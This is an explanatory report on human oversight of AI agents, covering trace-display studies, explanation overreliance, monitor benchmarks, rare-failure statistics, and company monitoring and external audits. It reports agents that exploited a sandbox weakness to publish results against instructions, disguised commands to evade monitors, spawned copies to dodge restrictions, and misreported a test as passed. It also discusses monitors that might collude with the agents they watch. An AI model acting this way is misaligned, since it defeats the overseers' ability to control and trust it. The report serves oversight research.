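People are poor at telling a faithful account from a plausible one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to hard science and mathematics problems. Some participants also saw R1's own reasoning. Others saw an explanation that DeepSeek V3, which had played no part in producing the answer, wrote afterwards to defend it. Participants said V3's explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of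 cases, compared with 57% for R1's reasoning.

R1's reasoning isn't necessarily faithful either. Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose link between the correctness of a model's written reasoning and the correctness of its answer. The safest way to test an agent's account is to compare it with the outcome.

### What people missed in step-by-step traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft Research's interface for an agent that operates a web browser. The interface lists the agent's plan, describes each action, summarises groups of actions and stores screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents.

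In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and checked the results. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes for a family | 10 of 12 |

The one pizza error shows that an unfaithful log can mislead the person checking it. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

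In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price for a child six times and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One of those two happened to be watching at the right moment, and the agent had prompted the other. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but said "I'm just gonna trust it".

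Some of these errors are partly a matter of definition. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed the estimate each wanted to handle the varying prices differently. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted as the work went on. A display can't show whether a result meets the user's requirements if the user hasn't settled them.

### Flowchart, citation and specification

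For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation display gave the answer and a written justification, with underlined phrases that people could click to see the relevant screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, each with a ticked or unticked box, and then the agent's assumptions. For a museum membership, one assumption might be that the family wouldn't bring guests.

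Participants judged finished answers and could always open the full trace. They could also reply that there wasn't enough information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

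People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website, but not that it misread the page. Still, people found it hard to follow a display that left out the process. They returned to the full trace eight times with the specification display, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display.

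The ranking is uncertain because each display had its own set of three tasks, and some sets may have been harder than others. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Trace2Flow, a system that turns an agent's finished run into a kind of flowchart. Each box opens to show that step's inputs, settings and outputs. Twenty people judged runs with or without the flowchart. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with it and 7 of 23 without it. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources, such as the prompt, the flowchart and the output.

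Being able to open each box and inspect the data may explain some of the difference from Microsoft's flowchart. The diagram was also compared with a weaker alternative, because people without it saw only a progress checklist and the result, not a full trace. Every run in the test contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the study can't show whether the diagram also made people reject correct work.

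### The combined interface

The third Microsoft study put the specification display next to the full trace. People could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the evidence for it, highlighted in the text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it.

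Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives each effect size as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
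|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose only because, with the new interface, people accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the old one.

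People's confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right. With the old interface, they were more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.0) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.6). With the new interface, the figures were 4.7 and 4.8, so sending low-confidence acceptances to a second reviewer would no longer have helped a company catch wrong answers.

A study of 12 people can reveal how a display fails, but it can't measure effects precisely. The interval for accuracy includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain. The interval for finding errors faster includes zero, so the improvement may be due to chance. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and only barely. That result came from 11 judgements with each interface and is one of several comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely, though it fits what people said in the second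 study about trusting a reasonable process.

The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. A working product would need software to produce the ticks, and that software would make its own mistakes. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

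The checks also took a lot of effort. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, checking all 100 at the rates measured with the new interface would take about six hours and catch five or six of the errors.

### Live evidence pages

HANSEL, built by Zhang and colleagues, lets people check a web agent's answer on the pages it came from. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. A language model reads the request, the answer and the trace, and picks out the pages the answer depends on. HANSEL opens these pages and repeats the agent's clicks and searches, so each page has the same filters and sorting as when the agent used it. It then highlights the relevant parts in red.

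In one real run, the agent searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The highlighting drew attention to the location, and the user could change it on the page and see the correct results without starting again. An ordinary link might have opened the site without the student filter or price sorting.

HANSEL selects pages fairly well. It found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as important in the 96 runs, and 80% of the pages it selected were among those marked. It sometimes highlighted a supposed fact that appeared in the agent's reasoning but not on the page. HANSEL can also reveal missing evidence. One agent named a bar near a museum from "domain knowledge" without looking it up, so HANSEL would have no page to show for that answer.

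Fourteen people tested HANSEL against an interface that showed the agent's answer with links to its sources. Both versions included the full trace. Each person did eight tasks, and the agent's answer was wrong in half of them. When it was wrong, they had to notice the mistake and submit the right answer.

| Measure | Answer and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the final answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
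| Right final answers when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Right final answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

People saved a statistically significant amount of time with HANSEL because they finished half of the successful trials without leaving the interface. With the links, they did so in only 2 of 42 successful trials, and they often repeated the agent's search themselves. HANSEL led to four more right answers in 56, which isn't a significant difference, but confidence rose by far more than that could justify. Some participants merely checked that the agent had taken the expected steps.

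Both Microsoft's interface and HANSEL seem to save time more reliably than they help people catch errors. Neither study had people do the tasks without the agent, so neither shows that checking took less effort than doing the work.

HANSEL's method would also need changes for the session files. Unlike repeating a search, repeating a deletion might do harm, and the deleted files are no longer there to inspect. The harness would have to save a list of the files and their login status before the agent deleted anything.

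### Explanations and overreliance

Before agents were common, researchers were already studying how explanations affect overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reviews studies in which people and AI were about equally good at a task, and explanations appeared to make people rely more on the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. When the AI is better than the person, simply trusting it more improves decisions, so some earlier studies' reports that explanations improved decisions don't show that people understood the explanations.

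Palod and colleagues used exam problems that were too hard for most participants to solve alone, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
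| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Its figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for reasoning, because people who saw reasoning accepted more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. Only arguments on both sides noticeably increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47% could be chance.

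*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's recommendation, and that most explanations don't. If an agent explains, "I deleted these files because they were no longer in use," the developer has nothing to check. A list of the deleted files with their login dates would let the developer check that claim, even if it doesn't include the agent's reasoning.

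This argument would explain why the flowchart did badly and why HANSEL saved time. It explains less well why Microsoft's combined interface, which linked every requirement to its evidence, didn't help people catch more errors. One possible reason is that the interface made checking easier but also showed ticks, which let people skip checking.

### Two displays of the session-files run

The table shows two ways to present the clean-up. Of the 380 deleted files, 30 held logins that visitors had asked the site to keep.

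| Part of the display | Display that hides the problem | Display that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Cleaned up 380 old session files | Permanently deleted 380 of 412 session files, with no backup |
| Steps or assumptions | ✓ Listed folder ✓ Found old files ✓ Removed old files | The request did not define "old". The agent assumed "untouched for 30 days". It could also mean "login expired". |
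| Requirement | ✓ Old files gone | ? No valid logins deleted: unknown, because the agent never opened the login records |
| Comparison with login records | None | ✗ 30 deleted files belonged to visitors with valid logins (open list) |

Every line of the first display is accurate if the agent interpreted "old" correctly. The process looks reasonable, and the developer would probably accept it. The second display puts the irreversible action in the headline and labels the agent's interpretation of "old" as a guess.

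Most of the second display could come from the trace, but a separate program or a verifier agent would have to make the comparison with the login records, because the agent never opened them. Without that comparison, the developer would still see that the logins were unchecked and know which record to open.

The second display also takes longer to read, and a long run may involve dozens of assumptions. If the display lists them all, the developer may miss the one about saved logins. A participant in Microsoft's second study suggested sorting the assumptions by importance, but that requires a way to judge which ones matter.

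### Finding the decisions worth showing

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make that judgement about software. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each.

SpecGAP tests whether a monitor can spot omitted requirements. The researchers deleted 484 requirements from documents that described what a program should do, and left the code unchanged. One deleted requirement might be how to score unanswered questions in an exam. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened document doesn't specify, and propose a question about it for the user.

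In SilentSwap, the researchers changed each program's behaviour in five ways that its existing tests don't detect, and left the document the same. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might also accept answers with a similar meaning. For each change, they wrote a new test that the original code passes and the altered code fails, to confirm that the behaviour had changed. The monitor has to find all five changes.

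FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor gets the trace only up to the moment before the objection and must identify the decision the user should have been asked about. In one illustration, which closely resembles the clean-up example, an agent tidying up sessions plans to delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also built an "Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph" to make the material easier for a monitor to read. For a trace, it works as follows.

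1. A program splits the trace into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a tool call with its result. Each piece keeps a label that points to its source.
2. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity into a demand, an action and a response. In the clean-up, the demand is "clean up the old files", the action is the deletion and the response is the closing message.
3. It groups these activities by task and links a task to any earlier one that it mentions.
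4. The monitor, a language model, reads the result task by task and names the decision that most needs the user's confirmation, citing the evidence.

For code, the program instead groups conditions, operations and results, and links functions that call each other or share data. It builds the graph using fixed rules, without a language model, so the graph can't contain invented steps, although it can leave out relevant code.

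The table gives one measure for each part of the test, first with the ordinary material and then with the graph. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Monitor | Omitted requirements found | Altered code located | Disputed decision identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
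| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.48 |

The score for omitted requirements is F1, with half credit for a partial match. If a monitor reports six omissions when there are five, and gets two fully right and one partly right, its precision is 2.5/6, its recall is 2.5/5 and its F1 is 0.45. The score for altered code measures how much the lines the monitor cites overlap with the changed lines. For disputed decisions, a monitor gets 1 for naming the same decision, effect and question as the reference answer, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. Two other language models graded the omissions and the decisions.

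The graph helped most in locating altered code and less in identifying disputed decisions. The models ran with reasoning off or set low, so they might do better at higher settings.

These scores come from examples that all contain something to find, but in a separate test, half contained nothing the user needed to know. On the real sessions, GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 54% of those with an important decision and 16% of those without one. Without the graph, it flagged 46% and 36%, respectively. If one session in ten contained an important decision, about 27% of GLM-5.3's flags would be correct with the graph and 12% without it. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with an important decision but also 84% of the others, so its flags would hardly help anyone choose what to read.

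The researchers also connected the graph to Codex in a review step and tried it on five research tasks. In one task, Codex without the review step reported that a check of a live online service had passed. With the review step, it found that the check had used a stored response and told the user that the connection remained untested. Codex ran each task only once with the review step and once without it, so the results are only illustrative. The study also didn't measure whether people make better decisions when they see what the monitor found. The real sessions include only decisions that users noticed and objected to, so the test is missing harmful decisions that nobody noticed.

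Missing evidence explains few of the monitors' failures. Sun and colleagues traced the errors of three models that used the graph and found that, in every failure on the real sessions, the model had received the relevant events. A monitor could likewise read both the request and the deletion of the session files but show the developer some other decision. A display can guard against this with a fixed rule that puts every deletion, payment and outgoing message at the top, whether or not the monitor flags it.

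## Monitoring and auditing across many runs

A good display helps the developer judge one clean-up. But to learn how often clean-ups go wrong among 10,000 actions a week, or whether mistakes are becoming more common, someone has to look across many runs.

Monitoring is continuous and usually done by the company that operates the agents. Audits are planned, usually cover only a sample of runs, and often involve outsiders. A monitor can raise an alarm within seconds, but when it misses a problem, no alarm prompts anyone to investigate. An auditor arrives later and sees less, but can examine runs that the monitor passed to estimate how much it misses.

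Companies can test an agent before release, on tasks set up so that failures do no harm. They can also review real use, which includes situations that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the existing tests hadn't captured. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on asked for them to be published on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

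OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the misses to be minor. The set was small and OpenAI gives no catch rate, so this is weak evidence about how well the monitor works. The incidents are better evidence that tests alone weren't enough, since the company found the failures only by watching the model in use.

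### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a tester runs an agent many times and sees no failures. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this 3/n bound the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were 3/n, about 19 in 20 samples of size n would contain at least one failure, so a sample with no failures is strong evidence against a higher rate. The true rate may be far below 3/n, or zero.

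| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10,000 actions a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | About 600 a week |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 a week |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a week |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 every two years |

The developer's agents would need almost six years to complete three million actions, and someone would have to check every one. The company would probably have replaced the model several times by then, and evidence about an old model doesn't automatically apply to a new one.

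Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that a model can have a nonzero failure rate even if no failures appear in testing. They cite an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded anything in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, its true misgrading rate could still be about 0.1%. A sample with no failures also can't show whether safety training helped. In one of their own examples, 2,000 runs typically produced no failures either before or after the training, and they needed a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that failures had become rarer.

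The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on Anthropic's auto mode, for example, came from only 72 scenarios. If the scenario completely determined the result, the 720 attempts would count as only 72 independent runs, and the limit would rise from 0.4% to about 4%.

If reviewers catch only a share r of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(r · n). That is 4/n for a reviewer who catches 75% of planted errors, and about 22/n for one who catches dangerous commands as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's trial did (13.6%). At that lower rate, 1,000 actions that the reviewer found harmless could include 22 harmful ones.

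The runs must also resemble real use, because no formula can correct for differences between the two. A million clean-ups of tidy test folders are weak evidence of how a model will handle a folder that a backup program also reads, and a model may behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs may still matter to a company whose agents complete millions of them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates without waiting for the failures to happen.

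Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They take responses from a less safe version of the model, which fails often, and give each response a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the less safe version

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the harmful responses' weights divided by the total number of responses. Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, and the less safe version gives the same response once in 10. A sample of 1,000 responses from the less safe version will contain about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 from the original model would probably contain no harmful responses.

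Angell and colleagues create the less safe version by activation steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most probable answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the rates from this brute-force method with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

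The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the less safe version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original agent deletes a live folder through one command once in a million runs, and through another command once in 100,000 runs. The less safe version uses the first command in 10% of runs but the second as rarely as the original does. A sample of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain only the first command, so the estimate will be about one in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million. If the second command does turn up once, that run has a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about one in a thousand. An auditor who sees only the estimate can't detect either error.

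Reichherzer and colleagues found errors like these when they tested models on writing secure code. On one task, reweighting gave a failure rate 77 times too low, and on another, 11 times too high. Their own method, ALE, extrapolates instead. It compares a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then moves them back in the opposite direction, past the untrained model, until failures become common. On a logarithmic scale, the failure rate often follows a straight line over part of this path. The researchers measure the rate at one point on the line and follow it back:

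failure rate of the safe model = measured rate · exp(−s · distance)

Here s is the slope of the line, and the distance is how far the measured point lies from the safe model. Finding a slope normally takes measurements at several points, but ALE calculates it from one batch by averaging how quickly the probability of each failed run changes as the model moves along the path.

In one example, a model trained to compare secret tokens safely should avoid a plain equality test, whose timing can leak information about the secret. At a distance of 5.5, 124 of 1,024 runs (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.5, the safe model's failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000.

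ALE came within a factor of three of the directly measured rate in 37 of 41 test cases, some with rates of only a few in 100,000. It used about 1,000 labelled runs per batch, plus a larger number of unlabelled ones. On the more realistic coding tasks, its worst estimates were 8 times too low and 5 times too high. The tests covered only one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts. They also included only failures common enough to count directly. The method would be most useful for failures too rare to count, but nobody can confirm that the line stays straight for those.

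Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to estimate much lower rates. They changed the model's parameters to make a chosen event more common, while limiting how far the changed model drifted from the original. The limit matters because a response's weight in the estimate is a product over all its tokens. If the changed model makes each token in a 100-token response 10% more likely, the weight falls to about 1/14,000. Such small differences can make the weights vary so much that a few responses determine the estimate.

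The researchers tested the method on over 300 events with known probabilities, as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, with 128 samples per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within about a factor of 16 of the truth, on average. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. But many of the events were simple, such as certain tokens appearing, so that the researchers could calculate the true probabilities. An agent destroying a database is much harder to define and could happen in many more ways.

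Some methods avoid building a less safe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but periodically shift their sampling budget towards partial responses that seem likely to end in failure. They use the model's internal representations to identify these responses.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

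The methods above mostly estimate how often a model fails on a given request. A company also needs to know how bad the riskiest request will be among the many it hasn't seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from the riskiest requests in a small test.

The forecast starts from each test request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the request produces the bad behaviour. The highest probability grows with the number of requests. If p is the highest probability expected among n requests, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The forecast fits this pattern to the ten riskiest test requests and extends it to larger values of n.

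Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is the same as multiplying it by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in requests gives 5.2 for 10,000 requests and 3.9 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. A test with 1,000 requests might therefore produce no failures, even though a deployment with 100,000 would include a request that fails about one time in 50.

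In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and their method underestimated the probability of harmful output from the riskiest request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes far less computation than collecting and judging full answers.

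The forecasts assume that future requests will come from the same mix as the test requests. Attackers who learn what works will change the mix, and so will users who start giving agents new kinds of jobs. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, when the company can see whether the riskiest requests are changing.

### Agents that search for failures

Automated auditing can help find failures that these statistical methods can't count because nobody has defined them yet. One AI agent, the auditor, gets a broad instruction such as "see whether this agent deletes more than the user asked for". It invents situations, plays the user, simulates the results of tool calls and changes its approach when the agent being tested behaves well. A separate model scores the conversations, and people read the worst ones. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri works this way.

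To test the clean-up agent, the auditor might create a hundred folders with different mixtures of session files, backups and shared documents. It might find that the agent is careful with files called "backup" but deletes the same files when they are called "old". A person could find this too, but might not have time to try so many combinations.

A search shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. An auditor that tries 10,000 strange requests may find one that causes a failure but that no user would send. It may also miss common failures because it searches in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues suggest weighing evidence from both searches and forecasts, since the two rest on different assumptions.

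The forecasts can also help allocate a search budget. In one comparison, a tester could generate many requests with a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, or fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecast correctly picked the model that would find the riskier request 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the choice changed the risk found by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

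Auditors can also search existing traces. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, makes a tool called Docent that helps people turn a vague worry into a rubric, which is a written rule for deciding whether a trace contains a problem. A language model then applies the rubric to thousands of traces.

Suppose the developer worries that agents "sometimes go too far". Two readers could disagree about what that covers, so a more usable rubric might be "the agent deleted, overwrote or sent something that the request did not name, and did not ask first". Trying this on a few traces would soon raise questions, such as whether it should count if the agent deletes a temporary file that it made itself. The developer decides that it shouldn't, adds an exception and tries again.

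AI makes errors even when the rubric is clear. If overreach is rare, false alarms may outnumber real cases, so the share of flagged traces can overstate how often agents overreach. As with other AI labels, the developer can correct the estimate by checking a random sample by hand, preferably of traces that weren't used to refine the rubric. These checks may also reveal a problem that no rubric describes.

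### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. Monitoring these agents is demanding because they can work on the company's systems and may be able to see how its safeguards operate.

The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, running at its highest reasoning effort. It read everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls. Unlike the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, it also read whatever reasoning the agent wrote down, which may reveal what the agent is trying to do. The monitor sent more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. That is fast enough to investigate a suspicious run and limit the damage, but usually too slow to prevent a deletion.

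The monitor covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups that weren't yet connected to it. At that rate, about 10,000 of every ten million runs would go unmonitored, and unusual set-ups may be more likely than others to lack safeguards.

OpenAI found agents that disguised commands to get past a monitor, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, after an automated program had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began replying with instructions to delete login keys, apparently aimed at whoever was asking. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, though some readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

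Most of the problems seemed to come from agents trying too hard to finish a task. OpenAI reported no confirmed cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). With tens of millions of runs, the rule of three puts a very low upper limit on how often these occur, but only for behaviour that the monitor can recognise.

OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, along with others they hadn't noticed. This is useful evidence about ordinary misbehaviour, but if employees had reported 30 cases, the monitor could still miss up to 10% of similar ones. The result is poor evidence about hidden sabotage, which employees would probably not have noticed. To estimate what share of sabotage the monitor catches, testers would have to plant examples designed to avoid detection.

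A monitor that is one of OpenAI's latest models could also share the faults of the agents it reads, or choose not to report them. A researcher on the project acknowledged this risk and said that OpenAI checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models. Older models may be worse at spotting a clever evasion, but an agent would have to get past more than one monitor.

### Google DeepMind's plan

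*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) outlines Google DeepMind's plan for agents used inside Google. The plan treats an agent as a possible insider threat, like an employee who has access to the building and might misuse it. The aim is to have safeguards that still work if training has failed to make the agent safe, which doesn't require believing that it is hostile.

The plan breaks possible attacks into smaller steps, adapting a catalogue of hackers' methods that security teams already use. Other AI systems that Google trusts more then watch for those steps. Shah and Flynn list three measures of how well this works:

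- coverage, the share of activity that the monitors read;
- recall, the share of bad behaviour in that activity that they catch;
- time to response, how long it takes to act on what they find.

A weakness in one measure limits how much the others help. With 99.9% coverage and 80% recall, monitors would catch about 80% of bad behaviour, and raising coverage to 100% would hardly change that. If the response took an hour, even perfect recall wouldn't stop an agent from permanently deleting a file.

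The plan allows low-risk, reversible actions to be reviewed later, but requires a monitor that can block the most dangerous ones before they happen. It also calls for stricter safeguards as models get better at avoiding detection or causing harm. Monitors can start by reading an agent's reasoning, but may later need to rely on its behaviour or inspect the model's internal workings.

Google DeepMind has built a prototype that reviews coding agents' runs afterwards and passes suspicious ones to people. The company's researchers have analysed a million coding tasks and used what they learned to build a live monitor for Google's Gemini Spark agent, which looks for problems such as accidental deletion of data. Most of the flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, as at OpenAI. Shah and Flynn don't give the prototype's coverage, recall or response time, so outsiders can't yet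 tell how much of the plan is working.

### Outside assessors

A company that monitors its own agents chooses what to look for, how to grade it and what to publish. Outside assessors can check those choices, but for a long time they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do serious harm inside the company long before release. It also argues that this is too narrow, because the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model can't reveal those.

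METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily.

In October, Anthropic went further by giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to understand how tests can go wrong and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material.

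OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research and Transluce have described their roles.

According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

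Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce staff will assess how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly. The review could show whether a reassuring result from the tests deserves trust.

The assessors at OpenAI can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its principles for assessors, released in September, had included a request for time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay makes sense when a report would reveal a security hole, but less so when the report finds that the company ignored a risk, since the public may need to know that before the company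 releases another model.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September that outside assessors would get employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge.

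Assessors can plan fixed tasks properly and finish them in a few weeks. But an assessor who is allowed to examine only the alignment tests can't follow a lead into the monitoring system. More access doesn't guarantee a good audit. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Assessors also depend on companies to invite them back, which may discourage harsh conclusions even where the company has no veto.

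### Audit duties in law

Legal requirements could reduce that dependence. Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. Companies covered by the law can't decline an audit, though they may still have some choice of auditor.

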